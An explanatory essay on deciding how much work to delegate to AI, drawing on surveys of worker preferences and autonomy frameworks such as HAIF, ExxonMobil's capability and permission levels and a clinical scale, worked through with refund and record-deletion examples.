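Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, mainly through belief in the machine's ability. People were less willing to delegate tasks that need social skill or creativity. They most often chose 2, where the person leads and the AI assists. Few people chose 4, and no task averaged 3.5 or more, which Lubars and Tan would have counted as an overall preference for full automation.

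Motivation made little difference across the survey, but it seems to explain the ratings for some individual tasks. Reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged 1.8, while scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3. Respondents thought reading the story was less risky and trusted the machine about equally with both tasks, but they enjoyed reading the story far more. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, so this comparison is more an illustration than a finding.

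The survey predates ChatGPT, and most respondents had probably never used an AI that could do the task they were rating. Their low trust in machines is therefore out of date, and some of their reluctance to choose full automation may be too. The result for bedtime stories is less dated, since few parents read to their children only because no machine could.

The respondents also disagreed widely. Their agreement was 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for other people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most.

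### The Human Agency Scale

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University put similar questions to people who do the tasks for a living. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. They also asked 52 AI researchers and engineers what AI agents could already do. They created the Human Agency Scale to compare the answers. It is shown here with an invented example, a builder's quote for a kitchen extension.

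| Level | Definition | The quote |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task entirely on its own | The software reads the plans, prices the job and sends the quote |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | The estimator confirms one doubtful measurement |
| H3 | The AI and the human are equal partners and do better than either alone | The software prices the materials and the estimator judges the labour |
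| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed | The estimator plans the job and the software does the sums |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The estimator works through every line with the software |

The Human Agency Scale's numbers rise with human involvement, the reverse of most delegation scales. A machine working alone is at H1, but at Level 4 on the Human-to-Machine Scale and Level 10 on the Sheridan-Verplank ladder. Dan (2026), in *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, drew on the scale for a survey of students but reversed the numbering, so 4 means the AI does most of the work. The Human Agency Scale also has no level for work without any AI, so a worker who wants no AI has to say so in answer to a different question.

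Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task if it could do all of it. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), the average was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. Workers answered after the survey had prompted them to think about job losses and how much they enjoyed the task. Only 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6 percent averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17 percent of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, and workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed.

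In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred H3, equal partnership. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The experts saw less need for people and put 16 occupations mostly at H1, among them computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5 percent, and less for the remaining quarter or so.

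Part of this gap may be a disagreement about facts. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much involvement they would like. An estimator who answers H4 may love pricing jobs or think the software would get the labour wrong. If the software is better than the estimator realises, a demonstration might close the gap.

The question about wanting automation is a cleaner measure of preference. Combining it with the experts' ratings puts about 32 percent of tasks in what Shao and colleagues call the "red light" zone, where AI is capable of the task but workers do not want it automated. The researchers advise caution about deploying AI there.

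A task's average rating is still a poor guide to what any one worker wants. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in answers. Nearly all the rest was between people rating the same task. Differences between tasks accounted for 40 percent in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers chose those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. A firm would therefore need to ask its own estimators whether they would give up preparing quotes.

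### Stated preferences and actual use

More recent surveys extend the question beyond paid work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI, conducted between April and July 2026 and covering 45 everyday and work tasks. Respondents rated how much of a task they would want a fully capable AI to do, choosing "the entire amount" in 15 percent of ratings and "none" in 16 percent. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32 percent of ratings were "none". Personal finance divided people, as 19 percent chose "none" and 17 percent chose "the entire amount".

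Trust again had the strongest association with wanting automation. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation, both on five-point scales. Each additional point of worry about a less fulfilling life was associated with only 0.08 fewer points. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after accounting for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while a person keeps some control. Some respondents asked to approve an appointment before the AI confirmed it. But only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, while 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. People may take a final say for granted, but a designer cannot infer that from these answers.

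People's actual use of AI is different again. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study that found people usually set the direction in Claude conversations, rated 72 percent of those conversations H4 on the Human Agency Scale and 18 percent H1 or H2. At most 10 percent were therefore H3, the level workers most often preferred in 2025.

How much people delegated varied with the type of task, though nearly every type included conversations across the whole scale. People left most or all of the work to the AI in 59 percent of conversations about making presentations but only 5 percent of those about personal medical guidance. The medical figure may be weak evidence of preference, because a chatbot can only advise and the patient has to do the rest. The sample excluded Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for delegating longer work to agents,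 so it leaves out many of the people who delegate most.

In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, 65 percent of respondents described AI's role as working together with them and 35 percent as automation, but the company's analysis of actual use showed a nearly even split. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) also reports a nearly even split in January. Anthropic counts a request such as "translate this into French" as automation. The 72 percent and the even split therefore come from different definitions and different periods, and neither proves that people delegate more or less than they say they want to.

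People can also use less automation than they want. Dan surveyed 44 graduate students in computer science who already used AI for their courses. They wanted more automation than they used on most of 12 academic tasks. The gap was especially large for study plans and flashcards, where Dan suggests they found AI unreliable. For brainstorming essay ideas, their main concern was losing the ability to think critically, a concern that more reliable AI would not address.

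Continued use does not show that people trust the machine, either. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner's chatbot promised her an investor presentation, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had helped her achieve much more in life. A medical student said he had never had any trust to be broken. The study, partly by Google researchers, recruited only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on AI after a bad experience.

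### Whether preferences should bind

Some of the resistance to automation will probably fade as AI improves. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and 58 percent when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The increase fits Lubars and Tan's results, which suggest that trust depends mainly on perceived ability.

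Objections to automating a few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, did not change. These objections are mostly to replacement, as Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents in the same survey accepted AI as a support for human work. Some people object more broadly. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most American opponents of AI said that proof of its safety and benefits would not change their minds. All of these people were predicting how they would react to machines they had not seen, so both the shift and the refusals are uncertain.

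The evidence that familiarity changes preferences is weaker. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of it, by 0.16 points. Using AI may have made them want more automation, or people who already wanted it may have been more likely to try AI. General familiarity with language models had no clear effect. Claude Code users use automatic approval more as they gain experience, but that shows a change in habits, and their preferences may not have changed.

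Even if people come to prefer what they are used to, their later preference is not necessarily the better guide. Suppose the clerk stops phoning subcontractors and, two years later, is glad that the software does it. The clerk may have realized that the calls were a waste of time, or may have lost the skill and now find them frightening. One participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, because he feared he was "getting dumb". A firm that values a skill should decide whether to protect it before delegating the task, because people who have lost the skill may not miss it.

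Ignoring preferences also causes practical problems. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes workers who refuse to use required tools or deliberately produce poor work to make AI look bad. The "nearly a third" figure overstates resistance because it also includes workers who put company information into unapproved AI tools, and who may want more AI. But conflict over which tasks to automate could become common. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that workers associated tasks that AI is likely to affect with slightly more happiness and freedom than other tasks.

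Preference surveys cannot show how such conflicts will turn out. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that they mainly cover what workers want AI to do, not what happens once an employer has deployed it and decided who has authority over it and who answers for its work.

How far a worker's preference should limit delegation depends on the reason for it. In the 2025 Stanford survey, 28 percent of workers expressed worry or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45 percent doubted that it was accurate, capable or reliable, 23 percent feared for their jobs and 16 percent objected to its lack of human qualities. Doubts about accuracy should limit delegation until a fair test resolves them. Fear of losing a job is serious, but a promise to protect jobs would address it better than letting workers keep a tedious task. An objection to the absence of a person does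 not depend on how well the machine performs, so a better test score is no reason to override it.

It also matters whose preference it is. A patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a doctor has a strong claim, because the conversation is partly for the patient's benefit. A doctor who enjoys reading scans has a weaker claim if the machine reads them better, because patients' health would suffer if the doctor kept the task. When little is at stake, enjoyment can be reason enough to keep a task. If the clerk likes phoning subcontractors and the calls take an hour a week, the firm can let the clerk keep making them, but it should first ask the subcontractors, since some would probably prefer a text message.

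## Combining the ratings into one level

The building firm might find that software could phone its subcontractors accurately, cheaply and at little risk, but that the subcontractors would hate it. Many tasks get mixed ratings like these. The firm still has to decide who makes the calls, so it needs a rule for combining the ratings into one level, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the ratings.

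### Three ways to combine ratings

A weighted sum multiplies the points for each rating by a weight that reflects the rating's importance, then adds up the results. The total determines the level. Strengths can offset weaknesses, so software with an excellent record may reach a high level even if its results are hard to check.

Under a ceiling, each rating caps the task's level, and the lowest cap applies. The agent risk framework by Liu and colleagues works this way, since a single score of 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier. Ghanem proposes a slightly softer ceiling for security software. An action can reach the top level, where nobody supervises the machine, only if it meets four conditions: people can undo it quickly and automatically, it could do little harm, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence over the inputs. An action that meets only three can reach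 the level below, where the machine acts within preset limits and a person can step in.

Ghanem's conditions overlap, however. If an action could do serious harm but meets the other three conditions, and a person has time to review it, it also fits a lower level at which someone must approve it first. A firm would have to decide which level applies, and the lower one is safer.

A lookup table assigns a level to each combination of ratings. Afroogh and colleagues use a small grid, with risk on one side and complexity on the other. A table can treat two moderate weaknesses as worse than one, which a ceiling cannot, and it can still stop a strength from offsetting a serious weakness. Its drawback is size, because each additional rating multiplies the number of combinations.

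### HAIF's table

In HAIF, the framework for teams that share work with AI, Bara uses a lookup table with four ratings. Structuredness is how well defined the task is. Verifiability is low if checking the output takes deep expertise or is subjective, medium if it takes some effort, and high if a computer could check it objectively. The consequence of an error is low if the error stays inside the team and is easy to correct, medium if it reaches outsiders at moderate cost, and high if it could cause legal, financial, safety or reputational harm. Demonstrated capability is the quality the team has observed on this type of task, rated as unproven, emerging, established or mature.

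| Structuredness | Verifiability | Capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
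| Either one low | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

At Tier 1 a person does the work with help from the AI. At Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it. At Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20 percent. At Tier 4 the AI works within set limits, and people monitor those limits and audit periodically. "AI-restricted" means the team does not use AI for the task.

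Every AI system starts as unproven on a new type of task, however good it is at others, and only evidence from lower tiers can improve that rating. Bara recommends at least three cycles of work at Tier 1 before promotion, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3. A team working in two-week cycles would therefore need at least 32 weeks to reach Tier 4. Any team member can trigger a demotion, which is immediate after a critical error.

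Under these rules, if a task has serious consequences and the AI is unproven, the team must keep AI out, so the AI can never build up the record required for its use. The obvious way around this is to try it first where mistakes do little harm, for example on a copy of a database.

### A newsletter, a refund and a deletion

Suppose the garden centre chain is considering three tasks for AI. The first is drafting its monthly newsletter. The second is refunding customers who return a plant worth less than £20 with a receipt. The third is deleting the records of customers who left more than seven years ago, and for this the chain would use an agent it has never tried. It might rate them like this:

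| Task | Structuredness | Verifiability | Consequence of error | Demonstrated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter draft | Medium | Medium | Low | Established |
| Small refund | High | High | Low | Established |
| Deleting records | High | High | High | Unproven |

The weighted sum gives structuredness and verifiability 1 point for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. It reverses this scale for consequence, giving 3 points for low and 1 for high, and gives capability 1 to 4 points. With equal weights, totals range from 4 to 13, and the four tiers correspond to four equal bands of that range.

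For the ceiling, each rating permits the highest tier that HAIF's table ever gives it. For instance, medium structuredness permits at most Tier 2, and an unproven AI at most Tier 1.

| Task | Weighted sum | Ceiling | HAIF's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter draft | Tier 3 (10 points) | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Small refund | Tier 4 (12 points) | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Deleting records | Tier 2 (8 points) | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |

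The weighted sum allows the most delegation for all three tasks, which is most dangerous for the deletion. Under this rule, the untried agent would do the deletion and a person would review it. Six of the deletion's eight points come from clear instructions and easy checks, but neither would restore a record that the agent deleted by mistake.

Giving more weight to consequence does not solve the problem. The deletion would drop to Tier 1 only if consequence counted more than four and a half times as much as each of the other ratings. At five times the weight, the newsletter would rise to Tier 4, because its low consequence would outweigh all its other ratings.

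The ceiling and the table differ less. The ceiling matches the table in 13 of its 21 cells and is more permissive in the other eight. If a wrong refund had medium consequences, for example, the ceiling would allow Tier 3, since no single rating rules it out. The table gives Tier 2, on the view that medium consequences and a record that is not yet mature together justify a full review.

A ceiling does have the advantage of showing what to improve. Structuredness alone keeps the newsletter at Tier 2, so a more precise brief would raise it to Tier 3. A better record would not help until the brief improved.

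### Why adding ranks can mislead

All four ratings are ordinal, meaning they put steps in order without measuring the distances between them. Scoring low, medium and high verifiability as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps are equally far apart. If a computer can check a highly verifiable result in a second and an expert needs an hour to check a medium one, scores of 1, 2 and 5 would be just as reasonable.

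The second set of scores, applied to structuredness and verifiability, reverses the order of two of the tasks:

| Points for low, medium and high | Newsletter draft | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 |

The untried agent that deletes customer records now looks more suitable for autonomy than the one that drafts a newsletter, even though nobody has learned anything new about either task. Multiplying the points has the same defect. The newsletter leads 36 to 9 with the first set of scores, but the deletion leads 49 to 36 if "high" is scored as 7. Multiplication makes sense for actual quantities such as probabilities and dollars, as in the cost model for reviewing invoices.

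The refund is at least as good as the newsletter on every rating, so no choice of points can put the newsletter ahead, as long as better ratings earn more points. A sum is therefore safe when one task is at least as good as another in every respect, but those tasks can be compared without a sum.

Ceilings and lookup tables do not use points, so changing the points cannot affect them. Both still depend on someone's judgement about which tier each rating deserves, but that judgement is visible. A manager can look at the table and object that unproven agents should not get a pilot, whereas few managers would notice the effect of scoring "high" as 5.

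### Combinations the table leaves out

HAIF's four ratings can combine in 108 ways, and the table covers 87 of them. The other 21 come from seven combinations of structuredness, verifiability and capability, each with three possible levels of consequence. One of the seven is a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI's capability is emerging. The refund would have had these ratings as the AI's capability moved from unproven to established, so the gap affects the sort of task that a company would want to delegate first.

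If a better rating never lowers the tier, neighbouring rows limit which tiers a missing case can have. The refund with emerging capability, for example, must be at Tier 2 or Tier 3. This reasoning settles only one of the 21 missing cases, a task with medium structuredness, high verifiability, established capability and medium consequences, which must be at Tier 2. For the rest, a cautious team would use the tier of the nearest row with worse ratings.

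Bara's own example departs from the table too. It follows an imaginary software team that assigns tiers to six items of work, and three of them get a tier that no applicable row would give:

- Unit tests, with mature capability, high verifiability and low consequences, are at Tier 3. The table gives Tier 4 if they are highly structured. The promotion rules might explain this, because the team has used AI for only four months.
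- A script that moves customer data is at Tier 1, although its consequences are high and the AI's capability is only emerging. Every row that could apply excludes AI.
- User documentation, with emerging capability and medium ratings for verifiability and consequence, is at Tier 2. The table gives Tier 1 unless the task is highly structured, in which case it has no row.

In the story, the documentation needs heavy revision, and the team moves it to Tier 1 for the next cycle. This suggests that teams will treat the table as a starting point and that a team that overrides it should record why, though an invented story is not evidence that the table was right.

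### Capability and permission as separate levels

HAIF ends with one tier, but *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps two levels, one for what a system can do and one for what a company allows it to do. Its six authors all work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they designed the framework to extend the company's existing reviews of AI projects to agents.

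| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns simple results when someone calls it | Does one small task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people take all the actions ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out several steps under supervision ("eyes on") |
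| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves individual steps ("mind on") |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Makes and carries out decisions under policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") |

Capability sets the upper limit, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it is not, consider a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

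The acceptable level of risk depends on factors including the possible harm, how easily people can reverse an action, what safeguards exist and who would answer for a failure. Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the damage.

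ExxonMobil has used the framework for two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4. The company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. It lets the system act because people can check the results against independent records and reverse the repairs.

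The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2. No independent record can confirm its conclusions, which often depend on an engineer's judgement. Mistakes such as installing equipment of the wrong size down a well are also hard to undo.

Keeping the levels separate makes later changes easier to handle. If ExxonMobil builds a better way to reverse repairs, it can reconsider the allowance without assessing capability again.

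The framework has two weaknesses. It leaves the decisive question, whether the risk is acceptable, to each organisation's own questionnaire, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach different answers. Its capability levels also describe what kinds of work a system can do, not how often it does that work correctly. An agent that can plan and use tools is at C3 even if it fails one time in five. The garden centres' untried agent might well be at C4, and the risk review would have to account for the lack of testing. HAIF's rating for demonstrated capability covers this directly.

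### Whether to use a single number

Some researchers would object to all these rules because they reject levels altogether. The best-known criticism appeared in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. A task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy, concluded that they did little to help designers, and recommended abandoning the levels.

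The task force had three main objections to levels. They draw attention to the computer when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. They also imply that a machine operates at one level for a whole mission, although it may fly itself while a person chooses its targets, and the division may change before landing. Finally, planners had turned Sheridan's levels into a roadmap in which each step was a more advanced machine, but Sheridan had meant them to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment.

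The Defense Science Board proposed examining each design from three angles: which people it supports, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during the mission; and what the design sacrifices, such as the ability to cope with surprises. In its example of military drones, planners had expected 20 continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. A level of autonomy for the aircraft would not show how many people were needed to support it.

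Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) built on this criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, arguing that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability warrants is over-trust, and giving it less is under-reliance. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers managed in detail because a failure would have been so costly.

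These dimensions are close to the two scales that Zheng and colleagues use, but the two groups would judge ExxonMobil's systems differently. Both systems have less freedom than their capability would allow. Zheng and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, while Bradshaw and colleagues might call it under-reliance. The choice is easier to defend for the system that advises on wells than for the one that repairs data, because people can reverse the repairs.

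Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels do not always have a clear order. On the ExxonMobil scale, for example, an agent at A1 may carry out a small task when someone calls it, but an agent at A2 may only give advice. A2 covers more important work but permits less action, so it is not obviously the higher level.

#### Kaber's critique and the replies

David Kaber, who had tested ten levels of automation with Mica Endsley in the 1990s, reconsidered the approach in a 2018 paper. He acknowledged that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and that the theory behind them might not describe how people behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels and improve them, because designers find them handy and he thought nothing better was available. He proposed describing in more detail how each level affects performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and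 when something goes wrong.

The replies ranged from support to rejection. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the "degree of automation", a single ordering based on both the stage of the task and the level within it. He argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan also replied. In 2000 he had compared designers to bridge builders, who must start with intuition before they can use objective tools. Levels can be useful at that early stage even if they predict little.

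Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were the most critical. They looked at five studies whose participants were not students, including one of their own with nuclear plant operators. More automation improved routine performance in one study, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in three. In contrast, the 18 pooled experiments, most of which used students, showed a clear benefit. However, five studies are few, and the three that found no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

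Their evidence from practice is more persuasive. Several airlines began with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes.

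Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarised other replies. Cummings thought levels were useful only for classifying systems. Naikar objected that levels record who does what, but that designers also need to know who *could* do what if circumstances changed. As a compromise, Kaber suggested that designers use levels to sketch the first division of work and then turn to more detailed methods.

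Osmani (2026) makes the same argument about software agents in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, complaining that a single scale confuses how much freedom one agent has with how well a person can coordinate many agents. A programmer who closely supervises 20 agents and one who leaves a single agent alone all night do not belong on the same scale. Osmani still presents six levels in one sequence, which suggests that single scales are hard to do without.

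Much of this criticism is about designing machines. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* makes a useful distinction between who does what and how people and automation work together. Levels cover only the first. A designer has to consider both, but a manager deciding on permission has a narrower question, such as whether the software may issue a refund before anyone looks at it, and a level can specify that.

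A single number is therefore a reasonable outcome for a decision about one kind of action, but a poor summary of the evidence. The garden centres could assign "Tier 2" to both a newsletter with a vague brief and a refund with moderate consequences, but the first needs better instructions and the second needs a longer record. The company would lose that information if it kept only the tier, so it should also keep the separate ratings, just as the four-stage model keeps a profile of the task.

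### Whether two raters would agree

A level is of little use if it depends on who assigned it. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave it to future work to study how these judgements vary. No published study appears to have measured how often two people give the same task the same level on HAIF, TrustX ARC, the Human-to-Machine Scale or Zheng and colleagues' scales.

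The closest figure comes from the 2025 Stanford survey, in which workers and AI experts agreed on 26.9 percent of tasks. This is weak evidence of how often trained raters would agree, because the two groups knew different things and did not follow a common procedure.

A company could measure agreement itself by having two people rate the same tasks separately. It should allow for agreement by chance, which can be high when most tasks belong at one level. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, does this:

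kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater puts 80 percent of tasks at Tier 1 and 20 percent at Tier 2. They would agree on 68 percent of tasks by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Two careful people could easily rate the small refund differently. HAIF describes low consequences as internal and correctable, and medium ones as external and of moderate cost. A wrong £15 refund is external, but its cost is trivial. A rating of "low" puts the task at Tier 3, where someone checks one refund in five, while "medium" puts it at Tier 2, where someone checks them all. The company could settle this by adding to its definitions that any error costing less than £20 counts as low.

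## From a rating to a deployment decision

If the garden centre chain counts errors under £20 as low, its refund agent qualifies for Tier 3 of HAIF. The agent may then pay refunds by itself, and a person later checks one in five. But the rating is only an upper limit. The chain still has to decide in which circumstances the agent may pay and when to withdraw that permission.

### Seven decisions about a refund agent

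Suppose the chain makes 200 small refunds a week. Checking one takes a cashier a minute, which costs 25p, and a wrong refund costs about £15. The chain might set these thresholds:

| Step | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| State the operating conditions | Plants under £20, with a receipt less than 30 days old, refunded to the card that paid |
| Set the highest permitted level | Tier 3 |
| Enforce it technically | The payment system rejects refunds of £20 or more, second refunds on one receipt, and anything beyond £1,000 a day |
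| Run a trial at a lower level | Ten weeks at Tier 2, where a cashier approves each refund before payment |
| Promote on evidence | At most one wrong proposal in 300 blind comparisons |
| Demote on a trigger | Two wrong refunds among the 40 that staff check in a week |
| Name who answers for the decision | The head of shop operations, whose approval lapses after six months |

The limits belong in the payment system because an instruction alone cannot stop the agent from exceeding them. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a draft scale from the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, calls a policy meaningless if it confines an agent to test systems while the agent can still reach live ones. Enforcement software can allow an action, block and log it, or pass it to a person. For example, it would pass a £25 refund request to the cashier.

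HAIF's minimum at Tier 2 is five cycles, or ten weeks if each cycle lasts two weeks. Each week, the cashier decides 30 randomly chosen refunds before seeing the agent's proposals, and a manager settles any disagreement. Otherwise, a cashier who simply agreed with the agent would make its record look better than it was.

The limit of one error comes from the cost of checking. If cashiers catch 80 percent of errors, spending 25p to check a refund before payment is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 2.1 percent wrong (25p ÷ (80% × £15)). One error in 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.6 percent, so the chain can be fairly confident that the checks cost more than they save. Two errors would put the bound just above the break-even rate, and the agent would stay at Tier 2.

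The trigger for demotion is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the agent gets 0.5 percent of refunds wrong, two errors will appear among the 40 by chance about once a year. If its error rate jumps to 5 percent, perhaps because new tills print a different receipt, the trigger has a 60 percent chance of firing in the first week and 84 percent within two. The agent would return to Tier 2 the day the trigger fires and need a new trial to regain Tier 3. Reavis suggests that software could make some demotions automatically. For example, during a security incident, an agent that normally acts alone within set boundaries could drop to a level where a person approves every action.

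Reavis would also require more senior approval for higher levels, from the business owner at Level 1 of the draft scale to an executive who formally accepts the risk at Level 4. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends recording each decision in one row of a table. The row lists how independently the AI may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, and which events or expiry date will reopen the decision. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails needs different levels for reading and deleting, because it can safely read every mailbox but a wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. The expiry date is a particularly good idea because the permission ends unless somebody renews it.

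California already takes driverless cars through a similar sequence. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. For light vehicles, each phase requires at least 50,000 miles. Those miles alone are weak evidence, because if a fleet covered them without a crash, we could conclude by the rule of three only that it crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. An ordinary motorist with that crash rate would crash every year or two. The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

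California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the stated operating conditions. A manufacturer needs new approval to change the SAE level, add a type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. If problems appear, the department can reduce the fleet's size, shorten its hours or require a test driver in the car again. It lifts the restriction when the manufacturer's data show that the problem is fixed. These partial restrictions are valuable because a regulator that could only ban a fleet might wait too long to act.

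### A clinical scale with five levels

A wrong action in medicine can do far more harm than a mistaken £15 refund. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale for software that helps clinicians make decisions and can increasingly carry them out. The Journal of Medical Internet Research published it on 24 November. The last column below gives an invented example of a patient who takes a blood thinner.

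| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor the latest clotting tests |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription and sends it once the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose itself, within a range the clinic has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment for months, adjusting doses and tests as the patient's condition changes |

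Each level applies to one action within one task and workflow, so the same software could be rated A3 for booking a blood test and A2 for changing a dose. The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action and whether a person authorises it for that case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and how much its scope can adapt.

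Software moves from A1 to A2 when it starts preparing orders that are ready to carry out. At A1, a doctor who accepts the advice still has to write the prescription and may notice a mistake while doing so, whereas at A2 the doctor may need only one click to approve it. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Ensuring that it is informed will probably be hardest, because people readily approve commands they have not examined.

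Software moves from A2 to A3 when it acts without someone authorising each case at the time. If a doctor signs a dosing protocol in January and the software changes a patient's dose under it in March, the change is at A3. The clinic could not describe that change as human-confirmed, because the doctor confirmed only the protocol.

Two documents accompany the levels. An "automation scope of practice", named after the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do, records the software's permissions and operating conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital could draw one up. The hospital would divide the work into small tasks, rate each one's risk, urgency, ease of checking and need for a physician's judgement, and then require closer review where, for example, harm could be severe or irreversible.

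The second document, an "autonomy safety case", links the software's authority to evidence from where it will be used, and states the remaining risks. For the blood thinner, the clinic might argue that A3 is acceptable for stable adults because the software made no dangerous change in 600 supervised cases there. The clinic would have to state that the software has no data on medicines patients buy without a prescription. The argument would also depend on up-to-date test results, so the software should return to A2 if none arrived for a day. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when such conditions fail.

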